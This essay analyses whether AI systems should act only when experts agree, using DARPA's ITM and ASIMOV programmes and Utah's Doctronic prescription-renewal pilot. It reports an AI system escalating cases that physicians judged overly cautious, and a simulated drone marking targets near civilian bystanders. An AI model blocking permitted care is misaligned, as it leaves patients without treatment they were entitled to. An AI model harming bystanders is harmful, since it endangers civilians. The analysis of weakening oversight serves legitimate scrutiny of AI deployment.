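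A panel's religious makeup alone can decide whether a question passes the threshold. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 75% of theists disagreed that voluntary active euthanasia is permissible, but only 3.7% of atheists did. A panel of theists like these would reach a 75% threshold against euthanasia. On a panel with equal numbers of each, about 39% would be opposed, so at most 61% could be in favour and the system would have to abstain. Similarly, about 60% of theists and 10% of atheists thought abortion impermissible, so at most 65% of an evenly mixed panel could think it permissible. Among the actual respondents, 77.5% thought it permissible, which is enough to pass the threshold.

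Payment for organs is a better test of whether a panel can detect a controversy, because the dispute isn't mainly religious. About 85% of US bioethicists think such payment is impermissible, well above a 75% threshold. Yet about half of the American public supports it, according to *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024). An AI system that followed the bioethicists could turn away a willing seller despite this public disagreement.

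Gregg argues that bioethicists should be expected to differ from the public because they have training, evidence and practice in balancing competing values, and that moving towards public opinion just to win trust would make for bad bioethics. Cranston, who writes for a Christian medical association, thinks the survey mostly reflects the politics of secular universities. Both explanations could be partly true. The bioethicists may have thought harder than most people about the exploitation of poor donors, and may also have discussed it mainly with people who already agreed with them.

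The agreement rule doesn't require settling which explanation is right. The Andersons wanted to keep machines away from genuine moral disputes, and a dispute can be genuine even if fewer professors support one side. A cautious developer would therefore recruit panel members with different politics, religions and professions, and accept that the system will act less often.

### When the experts are wrong

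A diverse panel can still be wrong, and professional consensus on a moral question has sometimes reversed. *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961), by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, reported that about 90% of the doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital in the 1970s, and *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979) reported that 97% preferred to tell patients.

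At least one of these groups was wrong, unless the right answer had changed in between. It may have changed a little, because better treatment had made the disease less often fatal. But the main argument for telling patients, that they have a right to know what is happening to their own bodies, applied just as much in 1961. An agreement rule with a 90% threshold would have allowed an AI system to hide diagnoses from patients that year.

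Defenders of the rule can reply that it is a precaution. Forbidding a machine to act without a consensus doesn't imply that whatever experts agree on is right, just as a surgeon who refuses to operate without a second opinion isn't claiming that two surgeons are infallible. On this view, the rule prevents one kind of mistake, in which a machine takes sides in an unresolved dispute, and other safeguards must prevent the others.

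This reply is fair, so a single reversal doesn't refute the rule. But the reply also makes the rule much less reassuring, because precautions are most valuable when they catch mistakes nobody has noticed, and this one can only catch mistakes that some experts have already noticed. Handing the decision to a person wouldn't necessarily have helped either. With a 95% threshold, the system would have abstained in 1961 and passed the patient to a doctor, when nine in ten doctors preferred to say nothing.

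Asking the patients would have been more useful. In a 1950 survey by the surgeons Kelly and Friesen, 89 of 100 cancer patients said they preferred to know. On a panel made up equally of Oken's doctors and patients like these, about half the members would have favoured telling, and no reasonable threshold for agreement would have allowed an AI to conceal the diagnosis. People affected by a decision can be wrong too, but they are less likely to share a profession's blind spots.

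A panel's verdicts also need an expiry date. Oken's and Novack's surveys were less than twenty years apart, and doctors must have been divided for a long period in between. A system that kept using the 1961 verdicts would have gone on hiding diagnoses during that period and after nearly all doctors had come to think this was wrong. Polling the panel again every few years would have revealed the change, but it would also have meant withdrawing a permission the system already had.

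## Two US military programmes: matching one expert and scoring ethical difficulty

Under the agreement rule, an AI system must abstain when experts disagree. In the Moment (ITM), a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, instead targets decisions on which experts disagree and sets the system to decide as one particular expert would. A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV, tries to score how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. A developer could use the difficulty score to decide when a machine should abstain, but this would implement the agreement rule only if tasks scored higher when experts disagreed about them.

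### Decisions without an agreed answer

DARPA announced ITM in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Matt Turek, the programme manager, defined difficult decisions as those where "trusted decision-makers disagree", no right answer exists, and people face uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. He contrasted this with ordinary AI development, where people must agree on the right answers before testing a system against them.

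The programme began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Having a machine abstain is a poor option there, because a medic with a dozen casualties may have no time to decide the cases it leaves open.

Turek borrowed the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers compare a program's line with the range of lines experts drew. If the program's line usually falls within that range, they count it as comparable to a human's. The method works less well for triage. An organ has a real edge, and the experts' lines probably cluster around it. But if half the medics in a group would treat a wounded enemy first and half would treat him last, both choices fall within the range, and the comparison gives no reason to think either is right.

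### How the system copies a medic

The researchers start by measuring how a medic makes decisions. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe four attributes:

- Merit focus is how far a medic gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far a medic gives priority to patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
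- Personal safety is how far medics put their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

A medic's scores on these attributes make up a profile that the AI system tries to match. The software company Kitware built some of the systems. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that the language model rates how strongly each choice of patient reflects each attribute, and a formula, rather than the model, then picks the option closest to the profile. The model also writes out its reasons for the ratings so a person can check them.

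In an invented example, a soldier has caused a crash, and both he and a civilian have serious injuries. Two medics have slightly different profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. Medic A scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.6 for affiliation focus, and Medic B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The distance is the sum of the differences on the two attributes:

| Option | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
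|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| Treat the civilian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 1.0 |

The system treats the civilian first when set to match Medic A, and the soldier first when set to match Medic B. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a paper on Kitware's method, defines the correct choice as the one closest to the target, so both decisions would count as correct. A system could therefore score 100% for accuracy with both profiles while making opposite decisions about the same patients.

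*ALIGN* (2025) demonstrates a related system that uses written instructions to align the model. In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. With no alignment target set, the system treats the thief first. When set to give great weight to what people deserve, it treats the other person first because of that person's "moral merit".

On a battlefield, that choice could be unlawful. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A system might still use merit or affiliation to choose between patients with comparable injuries, but its developer would have to stop a medic's profile from outweighing medical need.

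### What the evaluation found

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. They analysed results from 64. Each participant answered questions that measured the four attributes. The researchers then showed them decisions by an AI system set to a profile like their own, another set to a very different profile, and a baseline system with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

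Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers aligned the systems on one attribute and 0.23 when they used several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The two findings are compatible because people can choose one system over another while trusting it only slightly more.

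Some evidence also suggests that the profiles capture more than how people answer questionnaires. McVay and colleagues report that people's scores predicted the order in which they treated patients in a virtual reality exercise, and which patients they evacuated.

The 85% comes from participants choosing between two AI systems. They could not keep the decision themselves, so the figure is not the share of decisions that medics would hand over to AI. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) nevertheless describes the programme's target in those terms, as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. In 2022 DARPA had planned to include a human triage professional's decisions for comparison, but the reported choice was only between AI systems, so it doesn't show whether medics would rather delegate to an aligned system than to a colleague.

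Medics may also react differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. In October 2025 British researchers used ITM's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's defence laboratory, participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI. Withholding this information is a good way to isolate the effect of shared values, but it makes the trials a poor predictor of whether people would delegate to something they knew was a machine. The analysis was still to come when the story appeared in March 2026.

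### Whose values the system should copy

None of these results shows that the aligned system made the right decisions. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. People may be most willing to delegate to a system that shares their mistakes. For example, most of the doctors in Oken's 1961 survey would presumably have preferred a system that hid cancer diagnoses to one that revealed them.

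The results also do not show that patients would accept the decisions, since all the participants were military medical staff. A medic with a high affiliation focus might delegate to a system that put the medic's own unit first, but a wounded civilian or a soldier from another unit might object.

Defenders of ITM can reply that the agreement rule doesn't protect these patients either. If a system abstains, the case goes to a medic, who decides by the same personal values that an aligned system would have copied. This is a good reply when the system matches the medic who would otherwise have made the decision. It is much weaker if an army uses one admired medic's profile in every field hospital, because one person's preferences would then affect thousands of patients who would otherwise have had different medics. A medic can also notice something the profile leaves out, such as a patient's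 fear, and make an exception.

Copying the patient's values would often be easier to justify. McVay and colleagues suggest that a future system could support patient advocates by taking account of a patient's lifestyle and treatment priorities. The project has also funded civilian research, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025). Someone choosing their own insurance bears most of the consequences, so it matters less whether other people share their priorities. In triage, however, patients compete for the same care, so a system can't follow all their wishes.

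ITM's method might make the agreement rule more practical. A panel can't meet while a patient is bleeding, but a system could quickly run the same case through the profiles of 50 medics. If 48 profiles led to the same choice, the system could act, and if they split evenly, it could call for a person. This would depend on how well the profiles predicted the medics' judgments in new cases. The simulated panel would also need several kinds of people, for the same reasons a real one does.

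ITM is moving towards more autonomy. In 2023 Turek expected its advances to support both fully automated decisions and ones that people could override, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*. The second phase began in April 2025, and Kitware describes its aim as "human-off-the-loop delegation". This phase has moved from triage to cyber security, where ITM's systems have to weigh goals such as keeping data confidential and keeping services available. Matching an expert's priorities seems easier to defend here, because the organisation that owns a network can legitimately decide which of these goals matters more to it.

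### Readiness levels for autonomous weapons

DARPA's ASIMOV programme pays contractors to develop tests for autonomous weapons and simulations in which to run them. It doesn't build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA set out the plan in a 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*. It modelled the programme on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

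DARPA (2024) chose seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. All of them start from the US defence department's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a readiness level with two parts. Two of the four researchers work for Lockheed Martin. A number shows how well the weapon complies with the law of war, and an optional letter shows an ethical capability that goes beyond the law:

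| Part of the level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it |
| 2 or higher | The weapon does better than the minimum |
| A | It deliberately reduces harm to civilians, beyond what the law requires |
| B | It supports honourable conduct |
| C | It offers some assurance about the justice of the war itself |
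| D | It helps soldiers to reason about difficult choices |

A weapon would get a separate level for each of the five principles, so it might score 2A for responsibility. The letters exist because an attack can be legal but wrong. Arkin and colleagues give the example of child soldiers. It may be legal to shoot at a child who is attacking, but a soldier should still consider whether there is another way out.

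The final level depends on three scores. Before any simulation begins, testers score the ethical difficulty of the mission and the ethical capability of the weapon, using the mission's description and the weapon's design and test records. They then simulate many versions of the mission and score what the weapon does. In one example, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a block of flats on another and a parked taxi nearby. Arkin and colleagues say they have developed several ways to score difficulty, but they don't explain them or report any test results.

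Keeping law and ethics separate is sensible, because honourable behaviour can't make up for an illegal attack. But the number looks more objective than it is. The law forbids excessive force, and two competent military lawyers could disagree about whether an attack on that convoy would be excessive. One might score the mission 0 and the other 1, and a commander who saw only one score would not know they disagreed. The letters can also hide disagreement, because a weapon could earn a D for helping soldiers think through a dilemma whether or not experts agree about what the soldiers should do.

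### What makes a task difficult

The most detailed results come from Kitware's team. Duality AI (2025), which supplied the simulator, named the team as one of its two ASIMOV partners. In *REBAR* (2026), Diller, Barnes and colleagues had a simulated drone search for targets such as a mobile radar. They divided the five principles into 135 things that a simulation can measure and scored the difficulty of each from 0 to 100.

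The score for recognising vehicles depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Each condition gets a rating, and the lowest rating becomes the score. For example, a flight in light rain and slightly thicker fog scores 20, because light rain is rated 20 and no other condition is rated lower. A flight through the thickest fog would score 10 even without rain.

Diller and colleagues chose the lowest rating so that a success would never overstate the drone's ability. This is reasonable for successes, but it makes failures harder to interpret. A drone that fails at difficulty 10 may have failed in easy conditions, or in thick fog that received a low rating because the day was dry.

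The readiness score has a similar quirk, because failing a test can raise it. In one worked example, a system passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and its score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100% confidence. In a second run, it fails the easiest test. Its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

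The benchmark still revealed a serious fault, which nobody needs a panel to see. Across 215 simulated set-ups, the drone was good at recognising objects and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders when it should have held back, even in set-ups with low difficulty scores. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

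Fog and rain matter morally because they make it easier to hit the wrong person. But they affect how hard a decision is to carry out, not how hard it is to know what to decide. Even on a clear day, when a drone could easily identify a radar on the roof of a block of flats, officers might disagree strongly about whether to attack it. In its call for proposals, DARPA wanted to learn how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects, but the vehicle scores mostly measure object detection.

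The other teams' published work doesn't use expert disagreement to score difficulty either. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), from the University of New South Wales, comes closest. It presents a method for setting how much weight each ethical consideration should get when a computer ranks situations for using a weapon. The team tried the method on two invented scenarios, in which "force protection" stands for the military benefit of attacking and "proportionality" for the ethical limits on force.

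| Source of the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Score of Scenario 1 | Score of Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data only | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Data and one expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

Adding one expert's estimates reversed the ranking. Akay and colleagues think this shows the importance of human judgement, but the reversal came from an odd feature of their formula, which gives a consideration more weight the further the expert's estimates are from the simulated data. Proportionality gained weight because the expert and the data differed about it, whether or not the expert thought it more important. If they had agreed exactly, its weight would have fallen to zero. The method therefore responds only to disagreement between one expert and a computer, and a second expert could have reversed the ranking again.

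*SEED-SET*, by Parashar, Li and colleagues, acknowledges that stakeholders judge ethical questions differently. Devesh Upadhyay and Chuchu Fan, who co-wrote it, are among the leaders of the ASIMOV team from Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper's method combines objective measurements with stakeholders' judgements to choose which scenarios to test next. However, language models stood in for the stakeholders. The study had no human subjects and took the ethical criteria as given, so it couldn't show how far real experts disagree.

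According to Copernical, CoVar has announced a plan to represent scenarios and a commander's intentions as networks of linked facts, and to calculate "ethical challenge ratings" from them. These ratings might capture more of what makes a choice morally hard than the weather does, depending on who decides which facts raise them.

A group of outside specialists in ethics, law and social effects advises DARPA and reviews the scenarios and the systems' performance. But under the programme's targets, by the end of the second phase a benchmark should be able to score 95% of scenarios, which DARPA calls coverage, and should return the correct level in 95% of trials when the details vary slightly. A benchmark could meet the second target by making the same contested judgement every time.

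Measuring disagreement would not be very hard. Diller and colleagues' 215 set-ups had only 12 difficulty levels, and many scenarios differ only in details like the direction of approach. A panel of officers, military lawyers and civilians could judge a few dozen basic scenarios, much as RAND's panels judge types of patient. Testers could then report case-level agreement next to the difficulty score. Combining the two would be a mistake, because a commander needs to know whether a mission is risky because the drone can't see well or because people disagree about whether to attack.

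### Putting numbers on military ethics

Some critics think the whole project is misguided. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative". In his view, people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some poor decisions and learning from them, which is very different from practising chess. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for ASIMOV funding, worried that soldiers would excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to do it. Another philosopher, whose team's application was rejected, found it absurd that DARPA was paying RTX to work out the ethics of weapons that RTX would make.

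An older project shows how a formula can hide a moral judgement. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, describe the "Metric of Evil", which the US Army funded to help commanders compare two possible actions. Its designers calibrated it to experts' verdicts on historical events. It adds up 27 kinds of harm:

E = Σ nᵢᴰ × mᵢꟳ × wᵢ

Here n is the amount of each harm, such as the number of people killed, m depends on whether the harm was intended or only foreseen, and w is the weight of that kind of harm. F controls how much intention matters, and D controls how much each additional harm counts. In one version, D was 0.85, which made killing 100 people only about 50 times as bad as killing one. Many ethicists would reject this. But a commander using the program would see only which action was less evil, and could not change D.

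The main reply to the critics is that armies will test these weapons anyway, and testers need some common measure. DARPA wants ASIMOV to give them a shared language for ethical performance. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the University of New South Wales project, thinks international debate about autonomous weapons has stayed too general, and he wants a way to evaluate particular systems (Arizona State University, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). ASIMOV's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to find out.

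The reply is convincing for some kinds of test. Evaluators can count how often a drone marks a target next to a bystander even if Asaro is right that a machine can't have moral character. A written benchmark is also easier to criticise than a contractor's private assurance that its weapon is safe. The conflict of interest is real, although DARPA requires a separate government team to check the contractors' benchmarks.

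*Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, by Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, suggests that such tests would be most useful for basic moral competence, such as whether a household robot would stop its work to keep a child from falling down the stairs. People mostly agree about cases like this, so a score can measure how often the machine gets them right. The paper calls for a shared set of benchmarks and argues that the field has concentrated too much on dilemmas. It also lists the lack of a single correct answer as an unsolved problem for any ethical benchmark. In contested cases, a score can still record what a weapon did and how consistently, but calling the result "readiness" assumes an answer to the question that the experts dispute.

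## Utah's AI prescription renewals: physician agreement as a condition of autonomy

Since January 2026, adults in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. At first a doctor must approve every renewal, but the state plans to reduce this supervision if the system performs well, judged partly by how often doctors agree with it. The case is more about clinical judgement than morality, because whether somebody should stay on a blood pressure drug is mostly a question of fact. It is relevant to the agreement rule because Utah already treats agreement with experts as part of the evidence for giving a deployed AI system more autonomy.

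### Three phases of supervision

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video appointments with doctors. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew prescriptions, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The field's regulator, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must consent.

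All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It lets Doctronic's AI system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician originally wrote it, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The list of drugs eligible for renewal covered 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). The list excludes controlled substances.

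A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against dispensing records. The patient then answers questions about whether the drug is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The system recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It must escalate if the information conflicts, the case is complex, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

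Escalation is a form of abstention, and a fairly safe one if a doctor is available soon. In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, but the system refused and transferred the request to a video chat.

The original agreement reduces supervision in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
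| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Axios reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and a state spokesperson said the same in *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). Under the original contract, however, 250 prescriptions in total were enough to advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state has since changed the contract so that each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must still approve the move to phase 2.

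The agreement's benchmarks for phase 1 include a "physician concordance rate", the rate at which reviewing physicians accept the system's decisions, but it sets no minimum. According to the Office's FAQ, a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" before supervision is relaxed, but the FAQ gives no number for Doctronic. Without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell whether a given rate is good enough, or whether the state chose the standard after seeing the results. Delphi researchers are supposed to set their thresholds in advance for the same reason.

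Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026. It also reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, whereas the original agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The pilot's first term ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision from the Office. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (1 December 2026) describes the pilot as still running.

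### What 250 reviews can show

Counting each drug group separately is an improvement, since 250 good decisions about antihistamines would be poor evidence about antidepressants. But the groups may still be too broad. If they match the classes in the original drug list, one combines aspirin with stronger anti-clotting drugs, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, and another combines melatonin, antidepressants and treatments for Parkinson's disease. A group could reach 250 mostly through its most common drugs, before physicians had seen many renewals of the others.

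Rare faults are also easy to miss in a small number of renewals. Suppose a fault makes the system recommend one dangerous renewal in every 500. The chance of seeing no dangerous renewals is about 61% after 250 renewals and about 8% after 1,250. Phase 2 would therefore probably reveal the problem if physicians reviewed every case and recognised the danger, but by then the patient might already have taken the drug. In phase 3, physicians would not review 90% to 95% of renewals unless a patient or pharmacist raised a concern.

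### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. According to the data sheet, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as the need for new laboratory work.

When the system recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. When the system escalated, physicians agreed in 69% of cases and thought the escalation overly cautious in 31%.

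These percentages are more informative together. If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions they thought the system was too cautious about, every 100 requests divide roughly like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| System escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The physician and the system agree on about 85 requests out of 100. They would agree on about 61 by chance, so kappa is about 0.61, just within the range that many researchers call high agreement. This kappa is better evidence for Doctronic than the 91% because it shows that the system can, to some extent, tell requests that physicians would approve from those they would question.

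Fierce Healthcare describes the sample behind this result as small. The physicians also checked the system's decisions instead of judging the cases blind, which probably increased agreement.

Doctors can make the system more or less cautious without changing how well it distinguishes patients who need escalation from those who don't. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If the system stopped escalating exactly the cases that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily, coverage would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice, a less cautious system would probably also approve some requests that it now rightly escalates. According to the state's data sheet, the Office welcomes overcaution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it. Deciding how much risk to accept for easier access to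 medicine depends on values more than any other part of this case does.

### Concordance and the agreement rule

Utah's test uses a concordance rate, which is an average over many cases, while the agreement rule applies to each case or type of case. Once the state accepts the average, the system may act on every renewal it recommends, including ones a physician would have questioned.

At the rates in the data sheet, between six and seven of every 100 requests would lead to a renewal that the reviewing physician would have delayed. In phase 1, the physician can get a laboratory result before approving the prescription. In phase 2, the patient may already have the drug when the physician asks for the result, and in phase 3, probably no physician will ask for it.

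Many of these renewals may be harmless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which physicians disagreed with its system and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk, which is reassuring, although the company was assessing its own system.

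The agreement rule would be more cautious but harder to apply, because several physicians would have to judge each type of patient in advance or each request as it came in. Utah's approach takes less work because it uses agreement to test the system, then stops measuring agreement in most cases.

### How 91% became 97%

When the first physician did not approve a recommended renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. According to the data sheet, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The first physician had accepted 91 in every 100, so the second must have accepted about six of the remaining nine.

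Sending only disputed renewals to a second physician can raise the agreement figure but never lower it. A disputed renewal counts as agreed if the second physician accepts it, while no second physician checks the renewals that the first accepted, so those always count as agreed.

The method would flatter a much worse system too. If two physicians judged independently and each accepted only 70% of its recommendations, at least one of them would accept 91%. If each accepted 91%, the share accepted by at least one would be

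1 − (0.09 × 0.09) = 99.2%

The actual figure is lower, at 97%, which suggests that the disputed renewals were more doubtful than the rest. The second physicians accepted about two-thirds of them, while the first physicians accepted 91% of all recommended renewals. Coincidentally, 99.2% also appears in Doctronic's proposal to the state, as the share of 500 urgent-care appointments in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's.

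A panel under the agreement rule would do the opposite, treating one physician's doubt as a reason to abstain. The published data do not show how often both physicians would accept a renewal, but a rough estimate is possible if the second physicians were as strict overall as the first. Of every 100 renewals, the second physicians accepted about six that the first had questioned. If they were equally strict, they would also have questioned about six that the first had accepted, leaving about 85 that both would accept.

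| What counts as agreement | Share of recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| At least one of two physicians accepts | 97% |
| The first physician accepts | 91% |
| Both physicians accept (estimate) | 85% |

Second reviews are still useful because they can show whether the first physician's objection was unusual, and Doctronic could learn from the roughly 3% of renewals that both physicians questioned. But the 97% figure should not be used to decide whether the system is ready for phase 2.

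### Agreeing as often as physicians do

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physician reviewers were agreeing with the system "as often as they agree with each other". This comparison is sensible because physicians don't always agree about renewals, so no system should be expected to match every one of them. If a system agrees with physicians as often as a colleague would, its decisions are at least not unusual.

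The estimate above allows a rough check of the claim. If, in every 100 renewals, two physicians would each question about six that the other accepted, they would disagree on about 12 and agree on about 88. That is slightly less than the 91% agreement between physicians and the system, so the claim is plausible.

However, a system with no clinical judgement could pass the same test. The system recommended renewal in every one of these cases, so a program that always recommended renewal, without reading anything about the patients, would also have matched the first physician 91% of the time. The comparison has to include escalated cases, and the published figures don't show how often two physicians would agree about those.

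The estimate also suggests that physicians often question different renewals. Two physicians who each accept 91% at random would agree about 84% of the time, so agreement of 88% gives a kappa of only about 0.27. Rounding in the published percentages could change that figure considerably, but the second physicians rejected most of the first physicians' objections. A reviewer who wants more information may therefore be reacting to a real danger, or may be more cautious than another reviewer.

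A bigger problem is that the test gets easier to pass as physicians disagree more. If physicians agreed with each other on only 60% of renewals, a system that agreed with them 60% of the time would pass. Under the agreement rule, the same disagreement would stop the system from acting. The state's comparison can therefore show whether a system performs like a typical physician, but not that the task is suitable for a machine to do alone.

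Supporters could reply that doctors in training also earn independence by satisfying senior doctors who don't always agree. The state's slides list a "digital residency" as one possible model for regulating AI. The comparison is reasonable until the company updates its software. Unlike a newly qualified doctor, an AI system can change overnight, and the new version may handle cases differently from the one physicians reviewed. TechTarget reports that Mello worries companies could make substantial changes after approval without facing as much scrutiny again. An update that affects renewal decisions should probably send the system back to phase 1.

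### Errors that physicians share with the system

Physicians reviewed the renewals using the information the system had gathered. If the system missed something important, the physician could easily miss it too, and the case would still count as agreement.

Dispensing records show which drugs a patient has collected, but a memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) describes what they could leave out. A full health record might also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, or a note that a hospital doctor had stopped the drug. If a patient taking a common type of antidepressant does not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, the system and the physician might both approve a renewal that neither would have approved with the full record.

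The Office replies that ordinary care often has the same weakness. Busy clinics approve renewals with little individual review, telehealth companies treat patients without seeing their earlier records, and Utah pharmacists may sometimes give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. Requiring full records would also exclude many of the people the pilot might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

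This is a good argument against holding Doctronic to a standard that ordinary clinics don't meet, but a weaker one for allowing renewals without a physician, and the memo acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. The memo also says the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the original list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself says kidney tests are relevant.

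As a compromise, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. The Office also proposed stricter rules for some drugs, including screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners and a physician visit after about 90 days. It has removed flecainide, used for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, used for headaches, from the list. These changes resemble the RAND/UCLA method because experts judge in advance which types of case are suitable. The changes could also prevent mistakes that a high concordance rate would hide.

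Another concern is that the published agreement rates come from physicians who work for Doctronic, which benefits when they agree with its system. Even conscientious reviewers may get used to the way it presents cases. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe for independent use.

The state has begun an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate Doctronic's data. Validation would show whether the company counted correctly, but it wouldn't reveal errors that the system shares with the reviewers. To find those, outside physicians would have to judge a sample of requests, including some that the first physician had accepted, without seeing the system's answer. They would also need some patients' full records to see how often the missing information would have changed the decision. Following patients for several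 months afterwards would be better still, because it would measure harm directly.

### The medical board's objection

Doctors on the state's own licensing board objected to the plan in a letter of 20 April, which called for the immediate suspension of the pilot pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. It warned that patients who keep renewing without one could stay on unsuitable treatment for years.

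The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal. The department says the system must show "consistent safety" before phase 2 and invites the board to examine concordance rates and other results.

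The reply answers the board's worry about patients in phase 1, but not the objection to later phases, when the physician's approval would come after the renewal or not at all. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that backed the board, similarly warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

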